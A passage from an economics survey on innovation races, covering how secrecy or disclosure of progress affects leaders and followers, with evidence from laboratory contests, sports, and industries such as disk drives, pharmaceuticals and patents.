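The effect on a lead is clearest when only one firm's progress is secret. Take the same prize, discount rate and costs as in the earlier example of Grossman and Shapiro's race. Firm A has publicly completed the first stage, and nobody but firm B knows whether B has done so. If the race goes on for long enough, Kocourek's equations give the efforts in the last column:

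| Firm and position | Effort if both firms' progress is public | Effort if only A's progress is public |
|---|---|---|
| A, while B is one stage behind | 0.469 | 0.569 |
| B, while one stage behind | 0.249 | 0.276 |
| A, once B has drawn level | 0.696 | 0.569 |
| B, once it has drawn level | 0.696 | 0.667 |

A cannot tell whether B has drawn level and puts the chance at 41 per cent, so it chooses an effort between what it would choose if it knew B was behind and what it would choose if it knew B was level. This gives B more reason to catch up, because drawing level is worth 0.333 of the prize to B if A doesn't notice, compared with 0.304 if A notices and speeds up. Once level, B works harder than A, because only B knows how close the race is. While B is still behind, A works about twice as hard as B.

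### Announcing a success to discourage a rival

A firm may want to give up this secrecy if the news would make its rival slow down. Kocourek considers firms that can prove they have completed a stage without revealing how they did it. The announcement discourages a rival that is still in the first stage, but encourages one that has secretly completed it too, because that rival now knows the race is close. The rival will also keep its own success secret from then on, which leaves the announcing firm less well informed.

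In Kocourek's calculations, firms announce a success at once only if research is hard, since the rival is then likely to stay behind for a long time. If research is easy, they never announce. If the difficulty is in between, each firm would like its rival to announce first. Whatever the difficulty, the firms do better when they can choose whether to announce than when announcements are impossible or compulsory.

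A firm that proves it has succeeded often reveals part of its method. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, weighs how much this helps a rival against how much the disclosure discourages it. In the model, a leader has finished the first stage of research and must decide whether to pay for the second. If the leader discloses its first-stage result, the follower learns that the leader means to continue, because a firm about to quit would not pay even a small cost to disclose.

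Suppose that first-stage results score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and that a finished product is worth on average a value halfway between its score and 100. The second stage costs 60. If both firms finish, competition reduces the value of each product by a fifth. A follower that sees the leader's result can close half the gap between a lower score of its own and the leader's. In equilibrium, the leader does one of three things:

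- With a score below 33, it quits.
- With a score between 33 and 67, it continues and discloses its result.
- With a score above 67, it continues in secret.

A follower that sees no disclosure can't tell whether the leader has a very good result or has quit. It thinks the two equally likely, and continues if its own score is at least 33. If it knows that the leader is continuing, it needs at least 50. Disclosing a score of 50 therefore reduces the chance that the follower continues from 67 to 50 per cent. Disclosing a score of 90 would raise that chance to 90 per cent, because the follower would learn so much from the result. A leader with a very good result may therefore disclose nothing.

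Whether the leader discloses its progress depends on costs and competition. When the second stage is cheap and competition between finished products is not too strong, disclosure can't drive the rival out, so the leader says nothing. When competition is strong and costs are moderate, the rival already assumes that a silent leader is continuing, and disclosure would only help the rival. When costs are high and competition is not too weak, there is an equilibrium in which a leader that continues always discloses, because even a well-informed rival finds the second stage too expensive.

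Gill cites figures for 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, of which 60 per cent reached the market at least six months after the announcement. Early disclosure therefore seems common, but the figures do not show how often companies use it to discourage a rival's research, because they also announce products early to stop customers from buying elsewhere.

News of a rival's success can also make a firm speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory whose warning about a dangerous capability also suggests that it has made progress. A rival that can still catch up may bring forward its own research, so the laboratories with the most valuable leads issue warnings less often. If the lead could not be overcome, the same news would discourage the rival.

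### Keeping a discovery secret

In Llambias and Murphy (2026), *Research Races*, a firm can see that a rival has made a discovery but can't build on it until the rival patents it or brings it to market. A firm that releases an early discovery secures the profit from it before a rival can claim it, but also lets the rival start work on the next stage. If the next stage is worth little, the firm may then stop its own research. A firm that keeps its discovery secret stays ahead, so it has more reason to continue.

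Just knowing that a rival has made a discovery can help a firm. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study two firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. Suppose development takes five years on average with the old technology. Finding the new technology takes two years on average, and developing the product with it takes another two. The new route is a year shorter, so both firms begin by looking for the new technology.

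Once one firm has found the new technology, the other's best choice changes. If the follower keeps looking, it has an even chance of finding the new technology before the leader finishes, and then an even chance of finishing first, or 25 per cent overall. If it goes back to the old technology, its chance of finishing first is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 29 per cent. A follower that knows about the discovery will therefore switch. If the leader keeps the discovery secret, the follower may keep looking for too long.

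The leader could instead patent the new technology and sell the follower a licence, which would bring the product to market sooner. But the follower would then learn its position in the race, and a follower with a better alternative will pay less for the licence. Kim and Poggi found that firms conceal the discovery when the prize is large and the law also strongly protects a firm that was already using an invention in secret when someone else patented it. A very large prize can therefore slow innovation by stopping technology from spreading.

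Competition may also lead firms to disclose discoveries too early. In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016), a firm that has made a discovery can keep improving it in secret before applying for a patent. The invention becomes more valuable the longer the firm waits, but a rival may be hiding a similar discovery and may patent first. Each firm therefore tends to patent sooner than would be best for society, unless other considerations, such as the chance of dropping out of later races, give it enough reason to wait.

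Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted the model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s and calculated that the best research time would be 43 per cent longer than the firms' own choice. They could not observe how quickly a secret invention gains value, so they chose the growth rates that best matched research times and returns in the industry. The 43 per cent figure shows how large the effect could be, but it does not directly measure firms' fear of being beaten to a patent.

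### Learning from a rival's failures

A firm can also gain an advantage by hiding what didn't work. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that can choose between a risky line of research and a safer one. A firm that discovers the risky line is a dead end keeps this to itself, because it benefits when its rival continues to pursue it.

Suppose that the safer line has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, and that a firm working on the dead end discovers its mistake at the same rate. If the first firm to find out tells its rival, both switch and each has an even chance of winning. If it says nothing, it has an even chance of winning before its rival switches, and if it hasn't won by then, it still has an even chance afterwards. Its overall chance of winning is therefore 75 per cent. Both firms may spend the same amount throughout. The rival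 isn't discouraged, because it doesn't know it is behind, but its work on the dead end is wasted.

Akcigit and Liu found that secrecy also wastes effort because firms abandon the risky line of research too early. In an extension, they designed a central scheme that rewards firms for sharing their findings promptly.

### When a rival's success is good news

A firm can also learn from a rival's success that the research is feasible. *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) includes this effect in a two-stage race. Neither firm knows at first whether the project is feasible. Each failure makes both firms more pessimistic, while the first success proves that it can be done. When the leader succeeds, the follower therefore has less chance of winning but knows that the project is feasible.

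Suppose that a period of full effort costs 1 and has a 50 per cent chance of completing a stage if the project is feasible, and that both firms put the chance of this at 30 per cent. Dosis and Muthoo's formulas give very different outcomes for two similar prizes:

| | Prize of 10 | Prize of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's effort before the first success (share of full effort) | 62% | 44% |
| Leader's effort after the first success | 100% | 100% |
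| Follower's effort after the first success | 0% | 100% |
| Value of the leader's position | 8.0 | 7.4 |

With a prize of 11, two firms in the second stage expect to earn 4.17 each. The follower has a 25 per cent chance of reaching that position in the next period, because it must succeed while the leader fails. This chance is worth 1.04, slightly more than the cost of 1, so the follower stays in. If it still thought the project had only a 30 per cent chance of being feasible, the chance of catching up would be worth 0.31 and it would quit. With a prize of 10, it would quit even if it were certain the project was feasible, because catching up would be worth only 0.92.

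The larger prize makes the leader worse off, because the leader now has a rival. Both firms foresee this and work less hard to become the leader. In this model, a slightly larger prize can therefore reduce effort early in the race and increase the follower's effort later.

Dosis and Muthoo give the example of Bednorz and Müller's superconductor. After another team presented a material that worked at a much higher temperature, hundreds of scientists rushed into the field. The example shows that a success can attract more research, but not that the followers worked harder than the leaders. In the model, the follower can only match the leader's effort, because both have the same maximum.

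A firm that knows less may benefit more from watching its rival. Awaya and Krishna (2019) study a race between a startup and an established firm that has better information about whether an innovation is feasible. They find an equilibrium in which the startup wins more often and earns more, because the established firm is well informed and so has less incentive to learn from its rival. If the difference in information is large, every equilibrium has this outcome.

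### Which conditions favour the leader

Public information favours increasing dominance most strongly when everyone already knows that the project is feasible. The follower then learns from the leader's success only that its own chance of winning has fallen, and the leader can respond as soon as the follower starts to catch up. If feasibility is in doubt, learning of the leader's success may bring the follower back to full effort, provided the prize is large enough to justify the cost of catching up.

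Secrecy about progress mostly weakens increasing dominance without producing action-reaction. A follower has more reason to try if the leader can't see it catching up, but while the follower is actually behind, the leader still spends more than it does in both the information-lag game and Kocourek's race. Secrecy about methods and dead ends, however, protects a lead, because the follower has to repeat the leader's work and mistakes.

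Secrecy also makes the patterns harder to recognise. In the example with firms A and B, an outsider who knew only that A had completed a stage might see B working at 0.667 and A at 0.569. This would look like action-reaction, although B had already caught up.

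## Evidence from laboratory contests, sports and tournaments

In a laboratory contest, the experimenter knows which competitor is ahead and how much each is spending, which an outsider watching two firms may not know. The experimenter can also choose who starts ahead. Volunteers usually compete for a small cash prize and pay for their effort out of their earnings. Leaders mostly spend more than followers, but followers keep trying in positions where, according to the theories, they should stop.

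### Races to a finishing line

Zizzo (2002) ran an experiment to test the model of a race in Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty*. Two players competed for a prize that went to the first to win ten battles, and each battle depended on both spending and luck. Leaders did not invest more than close followers, and followers did not reduce their investment as the gap widened. Level players did invest more near the end, as the model predicts. But investment rose with progress in general, so the model may not explain that increase.

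Two features of the design weaken this as evidence against increasing dominance. Players had a fixed budget, so anyone who spent heavily to get ahead had less left to spend once in the lead. They also had little chance to learn, since the experiment had only two races, according to Zou and Cai's *Group Size Effect in Sequential Multi-battle Contests*.

A recent experiment had no such budget and gave players ten races each. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, used the race in which a firm learns of its rival's latest move too late to respond. Their 94 players in Montreal needed 16 points of knowledge to win a prize of 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could do nothing, gain one point for 5 cents, or gain two points for 20 cents. If both invested, each also gained an extra point from the other's work. (Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability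 to learn from its rivals' research, which it has only if it does some research itself.)

The theory predicts that level players both go fast. Once a player is two or more points behind, it should quit, and the leader should proceed slowly to the finish. Players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time, much as predicted. But followers did not give up as soon as they should have:

| Points behind | No investment | Slow | Fast |
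|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Followers stopped almost every time only when they were five points or more behind. Leaders also worked harder than predicted, going fast 73 per cent of the time when they were two points ahead. This was a sensible response to followers who kept competing, because a slow leader would have let a fast follower gain a point.

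On the scale from 0 to 2, average effort was about 1.7 for level players, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. This is increasing dominance, but milder than the theory predicts. In the longer races that began with a two-point gap, pairs lost a fifth of what they could have earned together, while the theory predicts no loss. Some of the departure from the theory was due to inexperience, since play moved closer to the prediction in the second half of each session.

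Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more in the round after they had learned from each other, and concluded that such spillovers encourage research. The evidence for this is weak, because spillovers occurred only when both players had just invested. The higher investment may therefore reflect competition that was already under way.

Experiments on races without a finish have had similarly mixed results, as Kassab and Xie recount. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) found that players responded less to changes in the rules than a Markov perfect equilibrium implies. A version of the theory that allows for mistakes fitted the data much better. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) tested the model of step-by-step innovation and found, as it predicts, that tougher competition for customers made players who were level invest more and followers invest less.

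### Tugs-of-war and contests with several rivals

In a tug-of-war between equal sides, where the higher effort always wins a battle, theory predicts that both sides will compete hard in the first battle and that its winner will then meet little or no resistance. Deck and Sheremeta (2018), in *The tug-of-war in the laboratory*, found that players often spent less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later ones. Spending also tended to rise as the contest went on.

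These two departures are consistent with each other, because the first battle is worth a great deal only if it settles the contest. A player who expects the loser to fight on has reason to spend less at the start and save more for later battles.

Deck and Sheremeta also compared three ways of making the first battle less valuable. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100, a discount factor of 0.9 and a required lead of two, the first battle was worth 81. Raising the required lead to three, reducing the prize to 90 or lowering the discount factor to about 0.854 would each cut this to 72.9. The theory predicts that each change will reduce spending by the same amount, but in the experiment raising the required lead reduced it the most. Players seem to find distance from victory discouraging in itself, beyond its effect on the value of the prize.

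Zou and Cai ran contests with more than two players. They recruited 120 people at Virginia Tech to compete in groups of three or six, with a prize of 1,000 tokens, or 10 dollars, for the first to win two battles. Each group played under both the all-pay auction and the Tullock rule. In the second battle, one player was a victory ahead and the others had none:

| Rule and number of players | Leader, predicted | Leader, actual | Each follower, predicted | Each follower, actual |
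|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, 3 | 1 | 344 | 0 | 254 |
| All-pay auction, 6 | 1 | 509 | 0 | 156 |
| Tullock, 3 | 154 | 300 | 31 | 207 |
| Tullock, 6 | 162 | 345 | 15 | 131 |

In theory, followers stay in such a contest because luck gives them a chance of winning. These followers kept spending whether or not luck played a part, and those in groups of three spent more when it did not. As a result, players lost an average of between 282 and 453 tokens per contest, depending on the rule and group size.

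Followers did spend less when they had more rivals, and more of them dropped out, but the leader's higher spending brought only a modest advantage. In groups of three under the Tullock rule, the winner of the first battle took the prize 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 63 per cent expected if every player had an equal chance in every battle.

### Best-of-three contests

In a best-of-three contest, the first of two players to win two battles takes the prize. This is the shortest multi-stage race in which a player can fall behind, and it is simple enough to show where the prediction fails. In *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012) had 108 students play 20 such contests each, against a new opponent every time. The prize was 100 francs, worth 4 dollars, and the Tullock rule decided each battle.

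If the contest reaches a third round, each player should spend 25 and win half the time, for an expected profit of 25. In the second round, the leader therefore has 75 at stake, the difference between winning the prize now and going to a third round, while the follower has only 25. Spending under this rule is proportional to the stakes, so the leader should spend three times as much. Mago and colleagues call the resulting advantage strategic momentum, which is the discouragement effect described from the leader's side.

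In a second version, the winner of each round also received 25 francs, which should reduce the ratio to 1.7. In a third, the round payments remained but luck counted for more, and the stakes in the second round were exactly equal:

| Version | Leader's spending as a multiple of the follower's, predicted | Contests over in two rounds, predicted | Contests over in two rounds, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
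| Final prize only | 3.0 | 75% | 61% |
| With a payment for each round | 1.7 | 63% | 58% |
| With round payments and more luck | 1.0 | 50% | 51% |

Leaders outspent followers in both versions where the theory predicted it, but only by a factor of 1.2 or 1.3. In the version with equal stakes, the two spent almost the same amount. With only a final prize, the first-round winner took the contest about 80 per cent of the time, assuming even chances in any third round. The figure would be 75 per cent if the players always spent equally, and 87.5 per cent if they followed the theory. Discouragement therefore raised the first-round winner's chance of taking the contest by only about 5 percentage points.

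The players also spent more overall than predicted. When only the final prize was at stake, they spent an average of 61 francs each, compared with a prediction of 32. Mago and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including mistakes, misjudged odds, enjoyment of winning, a wish to beat the other player, and reluctance to quit after spending money.

A taste for winning can explain why followers persist, but only if players enjoy winning single rounds. Pleasure in winning the whole contest would act like a larger prize, making both players spend more but leaving the ratio at 3 to 1. Pleasure in winning a round acts like a payment for each round won. In the equations for this contest, a pleasure worth 54 francs per round would lower the ratio to 1.25, close to the observed ratio. It would also raise each player's total spending to about 70 francs, somewhat above the actual 61.

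### When the better player is ahead

Sports offer higher stakes and experienced competitors, but they make it harder to measure the effect of a lead, because the player who is ahead is usually the better one. Suppose that half of all tennis matches are even, that in the other half one player has an 80 per cent chance of winning any set, and that winning a set has no effect on what follows. The winner of the first set will still win the second in 50 per cent of the even matches and 68 per cent of the uneven ones, or 59 per cent overall. An observer who ignored the differences in ability would mistake this for momentum.

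The same problem can arise in a laboratory. People who habitually spend a lot are more likely to win the first round and will probably spend a lot in the second too. Kassab and Xie avoided much of this problem by assigning the starting positions and comparing the same people as leaders and as followers.

In *Testing Contest Theory*, Malueg and Yates (2010) used betting odds to select best-of-three tennis matches between evenly matched opponents. The winner of the first set was more likely to win the second, but in matches that reached a third set, the winner of the second had no significant advantage. This is the pattern expected from strategic momentum, since the stakes are unequal in the second set and equal in the third. If a recent victory gave players a psychological lift, it should have shown in the third set as well. Mago and colleagues also found no third-round advantage in their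 experiment, where they could observe spending as well as results.

Two players with equal betting odds may still differ in form that day, and the one in better form will tend to win both the first set and the second. After one set each, there is no longer reason to think that either is in better form. Differences in form would therefore produce much the same pattern as strategic momentum, so the third-set results are clearer evidence against a psychological lift than for the strategic explanation.

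*Does Success Breed Success?* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) comes closer to a controlled experiment by using shots that landed near the lines of the court. A shot that lands 3 centimetres inside the line is about as good as one 3 centimetres outside, but is much more likely to win the point. Comparing results on the next point therefore shows the effect of winning, with little influence from differences in skill or form. An earlier version of the paper describes ball-tracking data from 2005 to 2009.

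The economics consultancy Oxera explains in *Like an economist at Wimbledon* that the comparison covers balls within 6 centimetres of a line but leaves out those within 1 centimetre, because a ball that is barely out does not automatically lose the point.

Gauriot and Page found that winning a point made men more likely to win the next one. They consider this compatible with the leader having more at stake, but their comparison does not rule out increased confidence as the cause. They found no such effect for women, and the theories of research races do not explain the difference.

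Another kind of test varies how unpleasant it is to continue. Liu, Lu and Salvo (2021), in *Willingness to fight on*, found that long tennis matches become much rarer in hot or polluted conditions. In their model, a player who is behind must endure more play to win, so unpleasant conditions make an early lead more decisive. A psychological lift from winning would not obviously depend on the weather. However, heat could also shorten matches by exhausting the weaker player, which would widen the difference in ability without any decision to give up.

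### Slightly behind at half time

The best-known sporting evidence for action-reaction comes from basketball. In *Can Losing Lead to Winning?*, Berger and Pope (2011) studied more than 18,000 professional games. Teams that were one point behind at half time won more often than teams that were one point ahead, and about 6 percentage points more often than expected. The effect was smaller in college games.

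The comparison deals with the selection problem well because only a single basket separates the two groups, so they should be almost equally good. *Momentum in contests and its underlying behavioral mechanisms* (Kubitz, Page and Wan, 2024) mentions loss aversion as a possible reason. If losing hurts more than winning pleases, a team that is narrowly behind may try harder to avoid losing than its opponent tries to win.

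The result has not held up well in other data. Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2023), in *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, did not find it in Australian football, American football or rugby. In basketball, they found it in men's professional games from the years that Berger and Pope had studied, but not in games from other years, college games or the women's professional league. Taking all the sports together, they could not reject the possibility that being slightly behind has no effect, and any effect is probably small. The original finding was most likely due to chance or to something peculiar to those seasons.

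This removes the main sporting example of followers working harder, but it does not support increasing dominance either. If a narrow half-time lead discouraged the trailing team, the leaders would have done better than expected, and they did not.

### Tournaments with a public ranking

Online prediction contests resemble research more closely than tennis does. On the platform Kaggle, companies post a data set and a prize, and contestants compete to submit the computer model that makes the best predictions. They can submit repeatedly, and a public ranking shows the scores so far. A contestant who sees a high top score may give up or keep working to beat it.

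Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, asked which response is stronger. They fitted a model of contestants' decisions to Kaggle data and used it to simulate the same contests without a public ranking. They also ran student competitions with and without a ranking. On average, a public ranking improved contest results.

Seeing the leader's score therefore does not discourage contestants enough to harm the contest. Many may still quit without this showing in the average, because a large contest needs only a few people to keep improving. In a race between two firms, nobody is left to compete if one quits. Contestants also learn from a ranking what score is possible, much as a firm can learn from a rival's success that a project is feasible.

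### Why winners go on winning

Strategic discouragement depends on the future, because the leader has more to gain from the next victory than the follower does, while psychological momentum depends on past wins, which have raised one player's confidence or lowered the other's. A taste for winning makes everyone try harder and by itself favours neither side. An experimenter can tell strategic from psychological momentum by removing either the past or the future from a contest and seeing whether the winner's advantage survives.

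In *How success breeds success*, Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) ran an experiment with 438 students in Australia. Players competed in a best-of-three contest for 20 dollars by typing strings of characters backwards. They could stop at any time, and each second of work cost them half a cent. A lottery decided each round, and each player's chance of winning equaled their share of the completed strings.

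The lottery also solved the selection problem. Among players with a 60 per cent chance of winning the first round, for example, some won and some lost purely by luck. The researchers compared these winners and losers in the second round:

| Version of the contest | Effect of a first-round win on the chance of winning the second (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best-of-three | 20 | 9 to 30 |
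| Die decides the first round | 5 | −2 to 11 |
| Die decides the third round | 8 | 3 to 13 |
| Die decides the third round, and players see each other's first-round performance | 4 | −4 to 12 |

When a die decides the first round, the leader has not earned the lead but still has more at stake, so strategic momentum should remain. The experiment found no clear sign of it. When a die decides the third round, neither player has to exert effort in that round, so both have equal stakes in the second. Strategic momentum should then disappear, but first-round winners still did better.

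The last row suggests why. Once players could see exactly how well each had performed, they could learn nothing more about who was stronger from the result of the lottery, and the winners' advantage was no longer clear. Descamps and colleagues conclude that a victory matters mainly because players learn from it about their relative strength. A player who learns that they are probably the stronger one may rationally work harder. This effect is neither the strategic momentum in the usual models nor psychological momentum. Those models leave it out because they assume that players already know how strong they are.

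The estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter. The effect was 5 points when a die roll decided the lead and 8 points when the lead was earned, which is a small difference, and the ranges of the two estimates mostly overlap. The incentive was also weaker than in the contest for 100 francs. A full ten-minute round cost 3 dollars, so, leaving aside tiredness, the leader had at most 13 dollars at stake in the second round and the follower at least 7. That ratio of less than 2 to 1 should have produced less strategic momentum than the 3 to 1 in Mago and colleagues' experiment.

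The two experiments can be reconciled. In the experiment by Mago and colleagues, players chose how much money to spend and skill played no part, so winning the first round did not show who was stronger. First-round winners still spent more when their stakes were higher than the losers', but not when the stakes were equal. Both the stakes and what an early win reveals about strength can therefore matter, and their relative importance depends on how much the rivals already know about each other.

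Winning a contest can affect later performance even when it doesn't affect the later prize or opponent. In an experiment by Kubitz and colleagues, people played two contests with separate prizes and different opponents. Those who won the first did better in the second. The margin of victory made no difference, although a large win should have given players more evidence of their ability than a narrow one. The results best fit the explanation that people's taste for winning changes with experience, so that winners want the next prize more and losers want it less.

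Kubitz and colleagues also cite a study of judo by Cohen-Zada, Krumer and Shtudiner (2017). Among athletes with equal numbers of wins and losses, those who had won their latest fight were more likely to win a later one. This conflicts with the results from third sets in tennis and third rounds in the laboratory, where the latest winner had no advantage. Psychological momentum may exist in some settings, but it is less dependable than the response to unequal stakes.

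### From players to firms

A company is less able than a student to keep spending for the pleasure of winning. The followers in Zou and Cai's contests lost several dollars at a time, out of money the experimenters had given them. A firm that kept losing money for years would have to persuade its investors to cover the losses. Followers in business may therefore give up more readily than followers in a laboratory, although managers can enjoy winning too, and may be spending other people's money.

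Inexperience has the opposite effect. Players in Montreal behaved more as the theory predicts after a few races, but firms seldom run the same race twice, so their managers may misjudge a lead as badly as players do in the first contest of a session.

A research firm can also move its scientists to another project, which makes quitting more attractive than in sport. A tennis player who gives up a set saves some energy for the next one, and a basketball team that gives up at half time gains almost nothing.

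Learning which competitor is stronger probably matters more between firms than between students paired by ability in an experiment. Rival firms often know little about each other's methods and staff, so both may learn a good deal from an early success about which of them is better. The follower may then cut its budget because it has revised its view of its own chances, rather than because it has too far left to go, but an outsider would see the same cut in either case.

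The selection problem also applies fully to firms. Economists cannot tell from a company's record alone whether it led for ten years because it discouraged its rivals or because it had better researchers all along.

None of this evidence tests the main theoretical case for action-reaction, in which stored knowledge can produce a discovery without further work. Points in Kassab and Xie's race bring a player closer to the finish, but the player cannot win without further effort, and a tennis player who is a set ahead still has to win another. A timed game is closer to the theoretical case, because the team in front wins if neither side scores again. But a one-point lead at half time is too small for either team to relax, so we can infer little from the basketball results about what a leader with a large stock of knowledge would do.

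## Evidence from industries

To study real firms, economists need industries where records show which firm was ahead and which innovated next. Some of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because "ahead" can mean having better technology or a larger market share.

### Disk drives and computers

Hard disk drives suit this kind of study because progress is easy to measure by the amount of data that fits on a square inch of disk. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Lerner found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use, and where there were many entrants. Rivals probably react to each other less in those cases, which suggests that the race itself contributed to the trailing firms' greater innovation.

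However, Lerner did not measure effort. Czarnitzki and Kraft (2005) point out in *License Expenditures of Incumbents and Potential Entrants* that the study tracks gains in density and the time until a firm's next improved drive, not research spending. Suppose two firms spend the same amount and each releases a better drive every two years, one in odd years and the other in even years. The firm that is behind will always be the next to release a better drive, although neither is trying harder.

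The usual reference for high-end computers is Khanna's *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry* (1995). Steinmetz lists it alongside Lerner's study as evidence that the firm that is behind tries to catch up.

A newcomer to a market is a different kind of follower. Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, a draft of an article from 2017, studied the switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers. Firms that already sold the larger drives were slower to make the smaller ones than entrants were. Igami fitted a model to trade reports covering 1981 to 1998, then removed one influence at a time to see how the gap changed:

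| Simulation | Entrants' lead over incumbents in adopting the new drives (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fitted model | 10.3 |
| Incumbents ignore lost sales of old drives | 5.3 |
| Firms ignore their own effect on rivals' decisions | 16.5 |
| Incumbents and entrants pay the same cost to adopt | 51.7 |

Lost sales of old drives, the source of the replacement effect, account for about half of the gap. The draft gives 51 per cent, but its figures work out at 49. Incumbents would have been even slower if they had not wanted to get in before rivals.

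The last row is less certain. It relies on Igami's estimate that adoption cost incumbents 2.0 billion dollars and entrants 4.6 billion, which assumes that firms value next year's money at 0.88 of this year's. At 0.82, the estimates are 1.7 billion for incumbents and 1.4 billion for entrants, so the incumbents' cost advantage disappears. Igami preferred 0.88 because it better reproduced the number of firms making the new drives, although 0.82 fit individual firms' decisions better.

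Incumbents in this study led in the old drives, not the new ones. The results therefore support the replacement effect, but they don't show whether a firm with worse technology works harder.

Within an established generation of drives, leads lasted longer. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tests a racing model on the same industry from 1977 to 1997. In the model, small firms sell their own products when they pioneer a new generation. In a mature generation, they license their improvements to others, and the leaders keep their position. This resembles the contests with resets that Deng and colleagues describe, where a change of technology reopens the competition.

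Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied the long rivalry between Intel and its smaller competitor, AMD, in microprocessors. They estimated that processors would have improved 4.2 per cent faster without AMD. Processors last for years, so a monopolist has to compete with the chips it has already sold, and must make better ones if it wants customers to upgrade. The study compares one firm with two, so it doesn't show which of two rivals tries harder when one falls behind. But it does count against the idea that a leader keeps innovating only if it has a close follower.

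### Incumbents and challengers in Germany

*An Empirical Test of the Asymmetric Models on Innovative Activity* (Czarnitzki and Kraft, 2000), a working paper for a 2004 article, used survey data on about 3,500 German firms from 1992 to 1995. Firms trying to enter a new market invested more in research than incumbents, as in Reinganum's model. The survey asked firms why they innovated, so it also covers would-be entrants that never succeeded.

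Challengers might spend more on research even if being behind had no effect on their effort. A firm that wants to enter a new market usually needs a new product, while a firm defending its market share can also cut prices or advertise.

Czarnitzki and Kraft then looked at spending on licences for other people's inventions. Buying a licence involves much less uncertainty than research, so it is closer to the auction in which Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent outbids the entrant. They concluded that incumbents did spend more on licences than potential entrants.

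Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Among firms that innovated, the estimated effect on the logarithm of licence spending, compared with firms that had neither aim, was 0.97 for incumbents (standard error 0.48) and 0.38 for would-be entrants (standard error 0.77). Incumbents probably spent more than firms with neither aim, but the difference of 0.59 between incumbents and would-be entrants could easily be due to chance.

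*Endogenous Market Structures and Innovation by Leaders* (Czarnitzki, Etro and Kraft, 2014) finds that leaders spend more on research than other firms. It tests Etro's prediction that an incumbent able to commit first will outspend each rival when outsiders are free to enter. The data come from a 2005 survey of 1,857 German manufacturers. A firm counted as a leader if it described itself as larger than its main competitors, and each firm rated how seriously new entrants threatened its position.

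Under a strong threat of entry, leaders spent 0.78 per cent of their sales on research and other firms spent 0.42 per cent. Without a threat, other firms spent 0.81 per cent, and leaders' spending was not clearly different. The threat therefore seems to have widened the gap by making other firms cut back, while leaders kept spending at about the usual rate.

Measuring research spending as a share of sales also understates the difference in the amounts spent. If a leader has sales of 100 million euros and a rival has 40 million, they would spend 780,000 and 168,000 euros on research under a strong threat. Even if both spent 0.81 per cent of sales, the leader would spend 810,000 euros and the rival 324,000. Both cases show increasing dominance if the test is how much money each firm invests.

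These results don't contradict the earlier survey, because a smaller firm already in the market may lose customers to entrants, while a firm trying to enter a new market has no sales there to lose.

### Drug discovery

Company budgets combine many projects, so a race over any one of them can be hard to see in the totals. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, avoided this problem by obtaining internal records of individual research programmes at 10 pharmaceutical companies over more than 17 years. If the companies were racing, a company should have changed its spending on a type of drug when a rival did.

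Cockburn and Henderson found little sign that rivals reacted to each other's spending. Rivals' spending was only weakly correlated, and this correlation did not hold after they controlled for scientific opportunities open to all firms. Changes in rivals' spending were not correlated. A programme's budget mostly followed its own past level.

Cockburn and Henderson also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research was going well. In a race where the winner takes everything, a rival's success should leave less to discover. They took the positive link as evidence that knowledge spread widely between companies.

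They were careful not to conclude that companies ignored each other. If half the companies raised their spending by 10 per cent when a rival raised its own, and the other half cut theirs by 10 per cent, the average reaction would be zero even though every company reacted. This could happen in Doraszelski's model, where a firm's response depends on how much it already knows. The study covers only the search for promising drugs, and competition may work differently in clinical trials.

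### Patent races and the missing dropouts

Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, looked for races across the whole American patent system. The patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a second firm may apply for the same invention without knowing it has lost. The examiner then rejects the overlapping claims and cites the earlier application.

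In April 2005, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent that included a way of identifying events in the heart. Pacesetter filed an overlapping application eight months later. Both firms received patents, but the examiner rejected some of Pacesetter's claims.

Thompson and Kuhn found that 10 to 11 per cent of patents were in races of this kind. They saw the large number of races lasting well into development as support for models in which firms accumulate knowledge. But their data include a race only if both firms file an application. When a follower gives up early, only the other firm files, and its application looks the same as one from a firm that never had a rival. Thompson and Kuhn acknowledge that they miss these races.

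Suppose, for example, that 1,000 races begin, and the follower quits early in 400 of them. In another 300, the follower slows down but still has a hazard rate of 0.25 a year when the leader files. In the last 300, it keeps up its effort and has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year. The chance that the follower files within 18 months of the leader is 31 per cent if it slowed down and 53 per cent if it kept up its effort. The data will therefore contain about 94 races in which the follower slowed down and 158 in which it did not. Followers that kept up their effort make up 63 per cent of the sample, but only 30 per cent of the races that began.

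The bias therefore favours persistent competition in two ways, because followers that slow down are also less likely to appear in the data. The followers that Liu, Mian and Sufi expect to stop investing would not appear at all.

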